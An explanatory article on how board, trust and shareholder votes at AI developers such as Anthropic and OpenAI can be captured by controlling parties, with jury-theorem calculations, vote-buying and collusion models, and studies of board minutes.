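# Votes as a check on AI developers: boards, trusts, member votes and the problem of captured votes

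## What is voted on inside an AI developer, and who votes

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, is a company that trains large AI models and decides whether, when and to whom to release them. Like any company, it settles some decisions by vote. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and at some developers a safety committee or an outside trust also has a say. Many people who worry about advanced AI put some hope in these votes, because the company's commercial interest mostly favours moving fast.

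Whether the hope is justified depends on the voters. Often a person or group, such as a founder, chief executive, parent company or major investor, can decide who holds a voting seat or how a vote comes out. This is a controlling party. A captured vote is one that follows the controlling party's wishes, whatever the voter would have concluded alone. A board whose votes are captured still meets, passes resolutions and keeps minutes, so from outside it looks much like an independent board.

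### The layers at which people vote

Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, and it gives the board, not the owners, the power to run a company. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the directors manage the business or direct those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding charter) provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a law-school commentary, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law.

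Shareholders therefore vote only to elect directors, normally each year, and on a few large matters such as a merger, a dissolution or a change to the charter. Under the chapter that opens with Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, the default is one vote per share, but a charter can give some shares more votes than others, or none. Companies can use this to create share classes with different voting and financial rights, which lets founders sell most of a company and still control it. Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing has five classes, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the one for strategic business partners carries no general voting rights.

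A holding company can also own a block of votes, and its members first vote among themselves on how to cast it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have such a company, Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that its single share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and that each founder has one vote on how to use it. A majority of the seven directs the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four founders can decide a vote of all the shareholders.

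Trustees hold voting rights for a stated purpose, not for their own profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. According to NDTV Profit, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to install directors willing to do so. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation holds a roughly similar position above the company.

The board takes most of the important votes. It can delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, even one with a single director, but not the power to change the bylaws or to approve matters that by law also need a shareholder vote. Some people attend board meetings as non-voting observers, such as Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and became an observer on the company's board. Staff mostly advise, though many own shares and all can resign.

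| Decision | Who usually votes |
|---|---|
| Electing directors | Shareholders, or a trust or share class with that right |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Merging or selling the company | The board, then shareholders |
| Listing on a stock exchange | The board, plus shareholders if the charter has to change |
| Releasing a model | Often nobody: management decides, and a board committee may be able to stop it |
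| Changing a safety policy | Whoever the policy itself names |
| Testing budgets, team structure, what to train next | Nobody, as a rule: management decides |

The bottom three rows matter most for safety and have the least backing in company law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks from its models, is by its own description a "voluntary framework", and the company issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. The policy creates one unusual vote. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. But Anthropic wrote this requirement into its own policy and can amend it.

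Management can make large decisions without a vote. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and moved the work to other groups, according to a machine-written summary of press reports in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Officers can normally reorganise teams like this on their own authority, and doing so changes what information later reaches the people who vote.

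### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek long-term value for shareholders, and may look after anyone else only as a means to that end. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors have a wider duty. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires these directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the charter names.

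In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, do not have to pursue the highest price available when control changes hands (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The company, MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were independent, which helped the directors a good deal.

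In practice the form permits directors to hold back a profitable model more than it requires them to. A director who votes to hold one back has legal cover, and so does one who votes to release it, provided the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could approve it. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance directors strike, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that value, listing the company would lower the threshold from $30 billion of shares to $2 million, which would make a suit far easier to bring but no easier to win.

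OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, a stricter duty than they have on other subjects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this concession, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

### How a proposal reaches a vote

A matter comes to a vote only if someone with the power to raise it does so. In Delaware, only the board or people named in the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting of shareholders. Bylaws specify who can call a board meeting, and in practice the chair and the chief executive draw up most of the agenda.

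Officers and their staff then write the board papers. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies on those papers in good faith. The rule is sensible, since no outside director can check everything, but it gives directors little legal reason to check whether a reassuring report is accurate.

A vote counts only if enough members attend to form a quorum. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* explains that a quorum at shareholder meetings is meant to ensure that those who attend represent the whole body. By default, a board's quorum is a majority of its seats, and a majority of those present carries the motion. *The Case of the Insufficient Majority*, a lawyer's post about California's similar rule, gives the example of a seven-seat board, where four directors can meet and three can decide. Delaware lets bylaws lower the quorum to a third of the seats, so three of the seven could meet and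 two could decide.

A board needs a minimum number of directors to act. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that the last remaining director of a three-seat board had no valid authority to issue himself 25 million shares and grant himself a salary of $150,000. Charters and bylaws can also require a supermajority, such as two thirds. Unless they forbid it, a board can act without meeting, but only if every director consents in writing, so a single director who refuses can force a discussion.

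### One release, from test results to decision

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model. The path below is a generic one that roughly follows OpenAI's published procedure.

Staff begin by testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the results as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more abilities. A controlling party can influence the results before testing starts, because management sets the budget and deadline and picks the testers. A short round of tests tends to find less.

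Someone must then judge whether the results put the model in a higher risk tier. OpenAI fixes some score levels in advance, but the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, which leaves room for pressure. A chief executive who wants the release this month could get it by favouring the analyst who reads ambiguous results leniently, without falsifying anything.

The developer then adds safeguards, such as filters, monitoring or restricted access, and writes an account of the risk that remains. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then recommends to top leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The people who write and review these reports all work for the company, and the executives they advise can generally promote,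 move or dismiss them.

OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. No director has voted by this point.

Directors are the last to consider a release, if they consider it at all. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. At a typical developer, the chief executive would still influence when the committee hears of the release (two months before an announced launch, or two days), what summary it reads and how the question is worded. The wording can affect the outcome. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, for example, currently has two members, according to KSL. Under Delaware's default rules, both members of a two-person committee must attend and agree for a motion to pass. One doubter can therefore stop a release that needs the committee's approval, but one captured member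 is enough to let through a release that goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it.

### The routes of capture

The simplest way to capture a board's votes is to control who is appointed and removed. Whoever chooses the directors can pick people who already agree, and then has no need to pressure them. By default, holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director without cause, with two exceptions. If one class of shares elected the director, only that class can remove them without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter says otherwise.

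Money is a less visible influence on votes. A board normally sets its own members' pay, and directors, executives and staff often own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Under the law on public benefit corporations, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public benefit.

Personal ties are harder to weigh. KSL reported that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company, meaning that one holder or group has over half the votes for directors. Such a tie does not show that anyone's vote is captured, since relatives can disagree and old colleagues may vote alike because they think alike. But people who always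 vote alike, whatever their reason, form a bloc that in effect acts as one voter with several votes.

Whoever controls the information directors receive can influence even independent directors. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed that AI companies adopt a scheme common in banking, in which the managers who build the product handle its risks first, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal audit reports independently to the board. One criticism he collects is that the risk function may not realise it sees only what the product managers choose to show it. Directors are even further from the work than the risk function. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the scheme reduces risk, which he treats as a gap in the evidence rather than a sign that the scheme fails.

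Threats to leave can undo a vote without anyone capturing a director beforehand. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to resign. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he got his job back five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture investors and employees with valuable equity.

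Then there is the agenda. A controlling party that can keep a proposal off it has no need to capture any votes.

### Two meanings of "independent"

"Independent" means different things in company law and statistics. A director is legally independent if they pass a legal or stock-exchange test of having no disqualifying ties, while a vote is statistically independent if its errors are unrelated to the other voters' errors.

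Directors can be legally independent without their errors being independent, and the reverse is also possible. Five directors with no financial or family link to the company all pass the legal test, but if they all read the same twelve-page summary, and it omits a worrying test result, they will all make the same mistake. A quarrelsome founder with a huge shareholding fails the legal test but may make errors that no other director makes. Delaware's rules on conflicted deals concern only legal independence. If the key facts are disclosed and a majority of the disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence, the deal is largely safe from challenge, whether or not those directors reasoned separately.

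This affects the case for voting, which rests partly on the idea that several people will catch what one person misses. They will if they don't all rely on the same information. Other benefits depend less on independence. A vote leaves a record. Delaware requires an officer to record the proceedings of directors' meetings, and Greco and Guarnera advise boards of public benefit corporations to show in their minutes that they considered each of the interests they must balance. A vote also gives somebody formal power to refuse. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023, but their opponents needed a five-day public fight to reverse the decision.

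A captured vote may supply approval without judgement, and everyone else may become less careful as a result. Schuett quotes a version of this worry from the banking literature: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Most real boards probably have some captured votes and some free ones. The value of such a board's verdict depends on how many votes are captured, what majority is required, and whether the captured votes all favour the same side.

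## Theory: what a vote is worth when some voters are influenced

The case for letting a group decide goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published what is now known as the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, and one of them is correct whatever the group decides. Each member has the same probability p of picking the correct one, p is above one half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. Condorcet showed that a majority of the group is then more likely to be right than any single member. Adding members two at a time, to avoid ties, raises the probability further, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. For n voters the formula is

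P(majority right) = the sum, over every k above n/2, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right.

The formula depends heavily on its assumptions. If p is below one half, larger groups are less likely to reach a correct majority. Seven voters who are each right 40% of the time do so only 29.0% of the time. Independence matters because a majority corrects errors only when voters don't make them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If one member tosses the coin and the other six copy the result, the group's vote is no more reliable than a single toss.

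The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, even if nobody ever learns it. Whether a model would help someone make a weapon is such a question, but the theorem is less useful for deciding whether that danger is worth the benefits, which is partly a matter of values.

### Seven directors and one release

Suppose a board of seven votes on whether to release a model, and release needs four yes votes. Each free director has a 70% chance of voting correctly, whether the release is good or bad. Captured directors always vote yes. The 70% is an invented figure for someone who does better than chance but is often wrong.

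With no captured votes, the board stops a bad release if at least four directors vote no. The probability of exactly four no votes is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 22.7%. The probabilities of five, six and seven are 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%. The board therefore has an 87.4% chance of stopping the release, compared with 70% for one director.

If the controlling party has captured three of the seven directors, a bad release needs only one more yes vote, and the board stops it only if all four free directors vote no. The probability of that is 0.7⁴, or 24.0%, so about three in four bad releases pass even though the captured directors are a minority. With one captured vote the board stops 74.4% of bad releases, and with two it stops 52.8%, which is worse than the 70% a single free director would stop alone.

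The obvious fix is to raise the threshold. If a release needs six yes votes, the three captured directors need three of the four free directors to join them. On a bad release, the probability that at least three of the four mistakenly vote yes is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or 8.4%. The board therefore stops 91.6% of bad releases, slightly more than the uncaptured board did under the four-vote rule.

The drawback of the six-vote rule is that more good releases fail. With three captured directors, a good release fails under the four-vote rule only if all four free directors wrongly vote no, which happens 0.8% of the time. Under the six-vote rule, it fails if two or more of them wrongly vote no, which happens 34.8% of the time.

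| Yes votes needed | Bad releases stopped, nobody captured | Good releases blocked, nobody captured | Bad releases stopped, three captured for yes | Good releases blocked, three captured for yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 35.3% | 65.2% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 91.6% | 34.8% |
| 7 | 99.98% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 76.0% |

The best row depends on how common bad releases are and how much harm they do. Suppose one proposed release in twenty is bad and three directors are captured. Requiring five votes instead of four is then worthwhile if letting a bad release through does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Going from five to six is worthwhile only above 19 times, and from six to seven only above about 103 times. Those ratios are easy to accept for someone who thinks a bad release could be a catastrophe, but not for someone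 who thinks the worst case is an embarrassing product recall.

The person who writes the rule also has to guess how many votes are captured. If they require six votes to guard against three captured directors, but all seven turn out to be free, the board blocks two thirds of good releases. That board would soon come under pressure to change the rule.

### The same bloc can obstruct

If a controlling party wants a motion to fail and has captured three directors, those three vote no. Under the four-vote rule, a good release then passes only if all four free directors vote yes, so the board blocks 76.0% of good releases.

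If a board has n members and a motion needs q yes votes, a bloc of q can pass anything and a bloc of n − q + 1 can block anything. With seven directors, simple majority lets a bloc of four pass or block a motion, while the six-vote rule requires six to pass one and only two to block it. Each additional yes vote required makes approval harder to capture, but it also reduces the number of votes needed to block a motion by one.

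An investor with money in a competitor might want to block a release, but a controlling party probably more often wants to defeat a motion that restrains it, such as one to dismiss the chief executive or tighten a safety policy. At a developer where a release goes ahead unless the board votes to halt it, the three captured directors vote against the halt instead of for the release. If halting takes four votes, all four free directors must get it right, which again happens 24.0% of the time. If halting takes six, two captured directors can block it. A supermajority rule therefore protects against capture only when it applies to what the controlling party wants to do, and it protects that party when it applies to the halt.

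### Votes that are partly tied together

Most directors are neither captured nor fully independent, since they read the same papers, come from similar careers and talk to each other before the meeting. Preventing them from influencing each other would not make their votes statistically independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes. A secret ballot would not correct the effect of a misleading report that they have all read.

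Statisticians measure the tie with a correlation, r, which is 0 when one director's being right tells nothing about another's and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. For n independent votes, the share of correct votes varies from one decision to the next with variance v/n, where v is the variance of a single vote. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance becomes (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the number of independent votes that would vary as much:

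effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For seven directors at r = 0.5 this is 7/4, or 1.75. Expanding the board to thirteen raises it to 1.86. Adding more directors can never raise it above 1/r, which here is 2. At r = 0.1, a much weaker tie, seven directors count as 4.4 and the limit is 10.

The effective number measures spread, but accuracy also depends on how the votes are tied, so a board that knew its own correlation r would still not know its accuracy. Suppose that on half of all releases every director relies on one shared report, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the other half they judge separately, which makes the majority right 87.4% of the time. The correlation is 0.5, and the majority is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 87.4% = 78.7% of the time overall, about as often as with three independent directors. Suppose instead that releases differ in difficulty, so that nearly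 every director is right on some and nearly every director is fooled on others. If the chance of being right follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for a quantity between 0 and 1) with the same 70% average and the same correlation, the majority is right only 72.1% of the time.

The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in the early 1990s that the jury theorem can hold even when votes are correlated. Very large groups still approach certainty of deciding correctly if the average correlation between their votes is low enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) are less optimistic, concluding that, under assumptions they consider defensible, large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. Their model allows for facts that mislead everyone at once. A bigger group is more likely to vote the way the shared evidence points, even when it points the wrong way. If board papers mislead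 a typical reader on one release in ten, even an enormous board will be wrong on about one in ten.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a trade-off in this repair. To treat votes as independent, we have to take the shared influences as given, including the misleading ones. But once we take the misleading report as given, its readers are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. The theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are therefore each plausible alone but rarely together.

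Deliberation creates the same tension, because it gives directors more information but also makes their information more alike. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, study juries whose members learn over time while consensus ties their judgements together. On the seven-director board, the loss of independence can outweigh the gain from learning. Suppose long service raises each director's accuracy from 70% to 75%, but all the directors now rely on a shared view half the time. The majority is then right 84.0% of the time, down from 87.4% when the directors were less accurate but judged independently.

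One person can also influence the other voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a classic model in which each member copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose the leader is the chair of a seven-member board, each member judging alone is right 70% of the time, and each of the other six copies the chair half the time. The majority is then right 73.1% of the time, about three percentage points more often than the chair alone.

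If that chair is captured and always votes yes, the board stops only 11.7% of bad releases, compared with 24.0% when three directors are fully captured, even though only one vote is fully captured here. Occasional deference by six people is hard to see, and on average it gives the controlling party three more votes.

Honest agreement does far less damage than capture. If three of the seven directors always vote alike but judge on the merits with 70% accuracy, the board stops 76.6% of bad releases. That is about 11 points lower than with seven independent votes, while a bloc of the same size captured for yes lowers the rate by 63 points. The honest bloc sometimes votes for bad releases and against good ones, but it is right 70% of the time, whereas the captured bloc votes for every bad release.

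### Directors who think about each other's votes

All of these figures are based on the assumption that free directors vote for what they believe. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out in the 1990s that a sensible voter may not do this, and that the problem is worst when the vote must be unanimous.

Suppose a release needs yes votes from all seven directors, good and bad releases are equally common, and each director sees one piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. One director's evidence suggests that the model is dangerous. Their vote matters only if the other six all vote yes, because otherwise the release fails anyway. But if the other six have voted yes based on their own evidence, six pieces of evidence point to a good release and one to a bad one. The odds that the release is good are then (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so a director who wants the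 right outcome should ignore their own evidence and vote yes.

If everyone reasons this way, the yes votes carry no information, so nobody should defer to them. In the stable outcome, directors who see danger vote yes only some of the time. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, they vote yes about 70% of the time, and the board passes 19.2% of bad releases and blocks 48.3% of good ones. Under simple majority with honest votes, each of those figures is 12.6%. The unanimity rule, adopted to prevent bad releases, therefore lets more of them through than simple majority does, and it also blocks more good ones.

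Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real juries, the possibility of a mistrial and communication before the vote, and finds conditions under which honest voting is stable again. Under those conditions, unanimity avoids errors better than any other rule. This defence may apply quite well to boards, because a failed board vote is a lot like a mistrial in that management can run more tests and bring the release back next month. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many subjects under the unanimity rule voted against their own evidence, roughly as predicted, but the groups' decisions departed from the theory.

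Another objection is that people care about voting sincerely, and even a small wish to do so outweighs a tiny chance of changing the outcome. This objection works for elections with millions of voters but is weaker for a board of seven, where a free director's vote decides the outcome 18.5% of the time under simple majority.

Strategic voting can even help a partly captured board. Under the four-vote rule with three directors captured for yes, a free director's vote matters only if the other three free directors have all voted no. A free director who knows this should sometimes vote no even when their own evidence looks fine. In the stable outcome, the board stops 50.8% of bad releases, up from 24.0%, and blocks 16.4% of good ones, up from 0.8%. This works only if the free directors know which colleagues are captured, which a controlling party has a strong reason to hide.

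### Buying a board for almost nothing

The analysis so far takes the captured votes as given and leaves out what it would cost to capture them. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows that a committee can be cheaper to buy than a single person, and in the extreme case can cost nothing. This weakens the argument for boards that seven directors would cost more to buy than one.

His example is a property developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours and build on it. The sale needs two of their three votes, and each neighbour would lose an amount θ (theta) if it went through. The developer promises to pay each neighbour slightly more than θ, but only if that neighbour's yes vote turns out to be decisive.

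Applied to the seven directors, suppose each would suffer a loss θ from the release, perhaps to their reputation. The controlling party tells each one: if exactly three others vote yes, and your yes carries it, I will more than make it up to you. The director then works through the cases:

- If four or more others vote yes, the release passes whatever this director does, and they lose θ either way.
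- If two or fewer others vote yes, it fails whatever they do.
- If exactly three others vote yes, voting yes costs θ but earns slightly more than θ.

For each director, voting yes is never worse than voting no and sometimes better, so all seven vote yes. The controlling party then owes nothing, because no single vote was decisive. The release passes unanimously even though all seven directors oppose it, and nothing in the minutes indicates a problem.

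The result does not depend on the number of directors, the size of θ, or whether the rule requires a supermajority, as long as it falls short of unanimity. Dal Bó notes that a single regulator who would lose their salary for approving a bad project is expensive to bribe, because the bribe has to cover the salary. Giving the same contract to every member of a regulatory committee has no effect, because no member ever has to be compensated.

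A threat can work the same way. A founder can let it be known that whoever casts the decisive no vote will lose their seat. This takes no money, and if everyone votes yes, the founder never has to carry out the threat.

If all seven directors vote no, none of them gains by switching alone, so that outcome is also stable. The controlling party can break it by adding a tiny payment for yes votes that are not decisive, which makes voting yes strictly better for each director whatever the others do. Dal Bó shows that discussing the matter and promising to vote no does not help, because each director still gains by breaking the promise. Enforceable promises do help, because directors who bind themselves beforehand to pay colleagues who vote no can raise the price as high as their own wealth allows.

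The controlling party must also be able to see how each director voted, since Dal Bó (2007), the published version of *Bribing Voters*, identifies the key condition as the ability to reward decisive votes differently. Without that ability, a controlling party that pays for each yes vote, decisive or not, must spend at least 4θ on the board of seven. If votes are secret and it can pay only according to the result, it must spend slightly more than 4θ. Either outcome is still inefficient from the directors' point of view, since their total loss is 7θ, but the controlling party has to spend a substantial amount. Board votes are easy to observe, because the chief executive is often in the room and an officer keeps a record. Whether boards should therefore vote in secret is a harder question, since secrecy also hides which directors gave in.

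The directors must also believe the offer. Nobody can sue over an unpaid bribe, so Dal Bó assumes that the controlling party deals with one committee after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word. It must look rich enough to pay, too. In his three-voter model, if the directors know all the offers and ignore any that add up to more than the controlling party stands to gain, near-costless capture still works whenever that gain exceeds the combined losses of two voters, which is what it would cost to buy a majority outright. Unlike an ordinary buyer, who hides how much they want something, the controlling party gets the votes more cheaply when its wealth and its interest in the result are obvious.

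The least realistic assumption seems to be that directors care only about the outcome and the money. Many would feel bad about voting for something dangerous, or fear being blamed for it, even if their vote made no difference. Dal Bó uses η for how much a member minds casting such a vote and θ for how strongly they oppose the outcome, and finds that buying a committee of three then costs the smaller of 2(η + θ) and 3η. If θ is 10, the price is 3 when η is 1 and 80 when η is 30. So the price depends mostly on how much each director minds their own vote, and rather little on how strongly they oppose the outcome.

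The voting rule also matters when some directors will refuse any offer. Dal Bó finds that if a fraction f of the members is incorruptible, a threshold of 1 − f is enough to prevent costless capture. If two of seven directors are incorruptible and five votes are needed, all five of the others must vote yes, so each is decisive and the controlling party must pay them all. An ordinary majority of four is enough if three directors are incorruptible, but six votes are needed if only one is.

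A unanimity rule prevents a controlling party from capturing a yes vote at no cost, but it makes a no vote free to buy. One no blocks the motion, so the controlling party offers to compensate each of two directors if theirs is the only no. Both vote no, so it pays neither of them.

Later models relax the assumption that everybody knows how strongly each member objects. In *Buying voters* (2024), three committee members each have a private degree of objection between 0 and 1, and the buyer offers a flat price for every yes vote. A member accepts if the price exceeds their objection multiplied by the probability that their vote is decisive. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds that, in the same set-up, offering each member 8/27, or 8/9 in total, guarantees that the motion passes, even if the members coordinate on the response that is worst for the buyer.

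Offering money to only two members would cost the buyer 2, because each of them would cast the deciding vote if the other accepted. Buying a larger majority than necessary is therefore cheaper, so a lopsided vote in favour is weak evidence that nobody influenced it.

### A supervisor who sides with the supervised

In Dal Bó's model, the controlling party buys votes on a matter where everyone knows the facts. A controlling party can also buy silence about the facts, and the standard model of this comes from the economist Jean Tirole. He argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both supervision and communication.

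In the model, a principal wants the work done properly but cannot see what the agent is doing, so it hires a supervisor to check. At an AI developer, the principal might be a trust or a nonprofit parent, the agent the chief executive, and the supervisor a director or the head of safety testing. When the supervisor finds evidence that the agent wants to hide from the principal, such as a bad test result, the agent offers the supervisor a favour in return for reporting that nothing was found.

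Suppose the chief executive would gain $10 million from a release that the bad result would stop. Favours to the supervisor lose value because they have to be indirect, such as a promotion, a consultancy or an introduction to investors. Say they are worth 40 cents in the dollar to the supervisor. The chief executive can then offer favours worth at most $4 million to the supervisor. If the principal promises the supervisor more than $4 million for producing a bad result, the contract is collusion-proof, because the supervisor gains more by producing the result than by accepting any favour the chief executive could offer. If bad results turn up on one release in ten, the contract costs the principal about $400,000 per release on average.

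Such a contract exists under fairly strict conditions. The evidence must be "hard", meaning that the supervisor can hide it but cannot make it up. The principal must be able to pay the reward, and avoiding a bad release must be worth more to them than the reward costs. The reward can be smaller when side deals lose more of their value in the transfer. The principal can also shrink it by reducing what the agent stands to gain, for example by not tying the chief executive's bonus to the release date. With hard evidence, the possibility of collusion may not cost the principal anything extra, as Kessler (2000) found in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, using a model where the supervisor monitors the agent's effort.

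"Soft" information, which nobody can verify, is harder to deal with. A log of what a model did in a test is hard evidence, but an overall judgement that the model is too risky to release is soft, and rewarding such warnings would also reward false ones. In one economic model of soft information, a supervisor who can collude is still worth having only if side deals lose some of their value in the transfer and, less intuitively, the supervisor's signal is at least somewhat noisy. Much of the judgement in a release decision is soft, including the final judgement about which risk tier a model belongs in.

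A more basic difficulty is that the agent may control the supervisor's contract. In Tirole's model, the principal sets the supervisor's pay. At a typical developer, the agent is the chief executive, who can promote or dismiss the supervisors, the people who run the safety tests.

Several supervisors are better than one, and the reason is the reverse of Dal Bó's result. A controlling party needs four of the seven directors to win a vote under simple majority. To hide a hard test result that all seven have seen, and that any of them could show to the principal, it needs all seven to keep quiet. Every director is then decisive, as under a unanimity rule, so the controlling party has to pay each of them. In the example, the $4 million of favours has to be split among seven people, so a reward of about $600,000 each for disclosing the result is enough to break the deal. This calculation holds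 only if the result reached all seven directors.

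## Experiments and studies of committees and boards

Researchers have tested parts of this theory using laboratory groups, the minutes of Israeli state companies, data on large American corporations and transcripts from the US central bank, but never at an AI developer.

### Seeing other people's estimates

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts that the English statistician Francis Galton collected 784 farmers' separate guesses at the weight of a slaughtered ox, and that the middle guess was very accurate.

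In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 participants factual questions with numerical answers and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw neither. Among participants who saw either, the estimates moved closer together but the group's average got no more accurate. The true value tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers, while participants became more confident.

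Suppose seven directors privately estimate the chance that a new model would help a weapons-maker, and their estimates range from 1% to 30%, with an average of 10%. After an hour's discussion, they all say between 8% and 12%. Anyone who reads the minutes will think the directors know the answer fairly precisely, but they may know no more than before.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that individual participants did improve, because most moved towards an average that was better than their own first guess. His point is fair if the aim is well-informed individuals, but this improvement helps a vote less if the members now share the same mistakes.

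Later experiments have found that social influence can either harm or help group judgment. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) compared two ways of paying people for their estimates. When participants were rewarded for their own accuracy, those who could see other answers moved towards the average and the group did worse. Rewarding them for the group's accuracy made the answers more diverse and the group better. A director who worries mainly about their own record is closer to the first case. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) cites many studies in which social influence helped both groups and individuals, and looks for part of the explanation in how the first estimates are spread.

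It also matters whom people follow. In the simulations of *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* (2018), averaging separate estimates works better than discussion when members have similar skills, but discussion works better in the long run when good and bad judges are mixed, because members learn who the good judges are. Discussion would therefore probably work better for a board with one AI specialist and six generalists, provided the generalists learn to follow the specialist and not whoever sounds most confident. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* (2021) cites work in which people changed their predictions for the worse after seeing how confident others were.

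These studies are good evidence about cause and effect because the experimenters know the true answers and control what each person sees. But the participants mostly estimate numbers on topics like geography, and nobody in the group gains from a wrong answer. The experiments measure honest influence, so a controlling party could well do more damage.

### What the minutes of board meetings record

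Board meetings are private, and most researchers infer what directors do from public facts such as who sits on the board and when a chief executive leaves. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) instead uses the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government holds a large stake. Each company provided complete records for one year between 2007 and 2009. The records covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 decisions and updates by hand.

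| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The board voted against the chief executive's proposal | 0.9% of decisions |
| The board accepted the proposal only in part | 1.5% of decisions |
| The directors' vote was not unanimous | 3.3% of decisions |
| Management offered the board more than one option | 1% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% of issues |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of issues |

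If seven directors voted independently and split on only 3.3% of decisions, each must have favoured the proposal about 99.5% of the time. Either nearly every proposal was plainly fine or the directors were not voting independently. Both are probably true, since the decisions included routine matters such as approving minutes.

The low rate of dissent could mean that the chief executives had captured their boards, or that people settled disputes before the vote. The minutes contain examples that fit each reading. At two companies, the directors thought the chief executive's budget was far too big. One board made its chief executive cut the budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved it unchanged. Both boards objected, but anyone looking only at the votes would see one dispute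 and one routine approval. Directors often disagreed openly in discussion, and in many cases those in the minority then voted with the majority.

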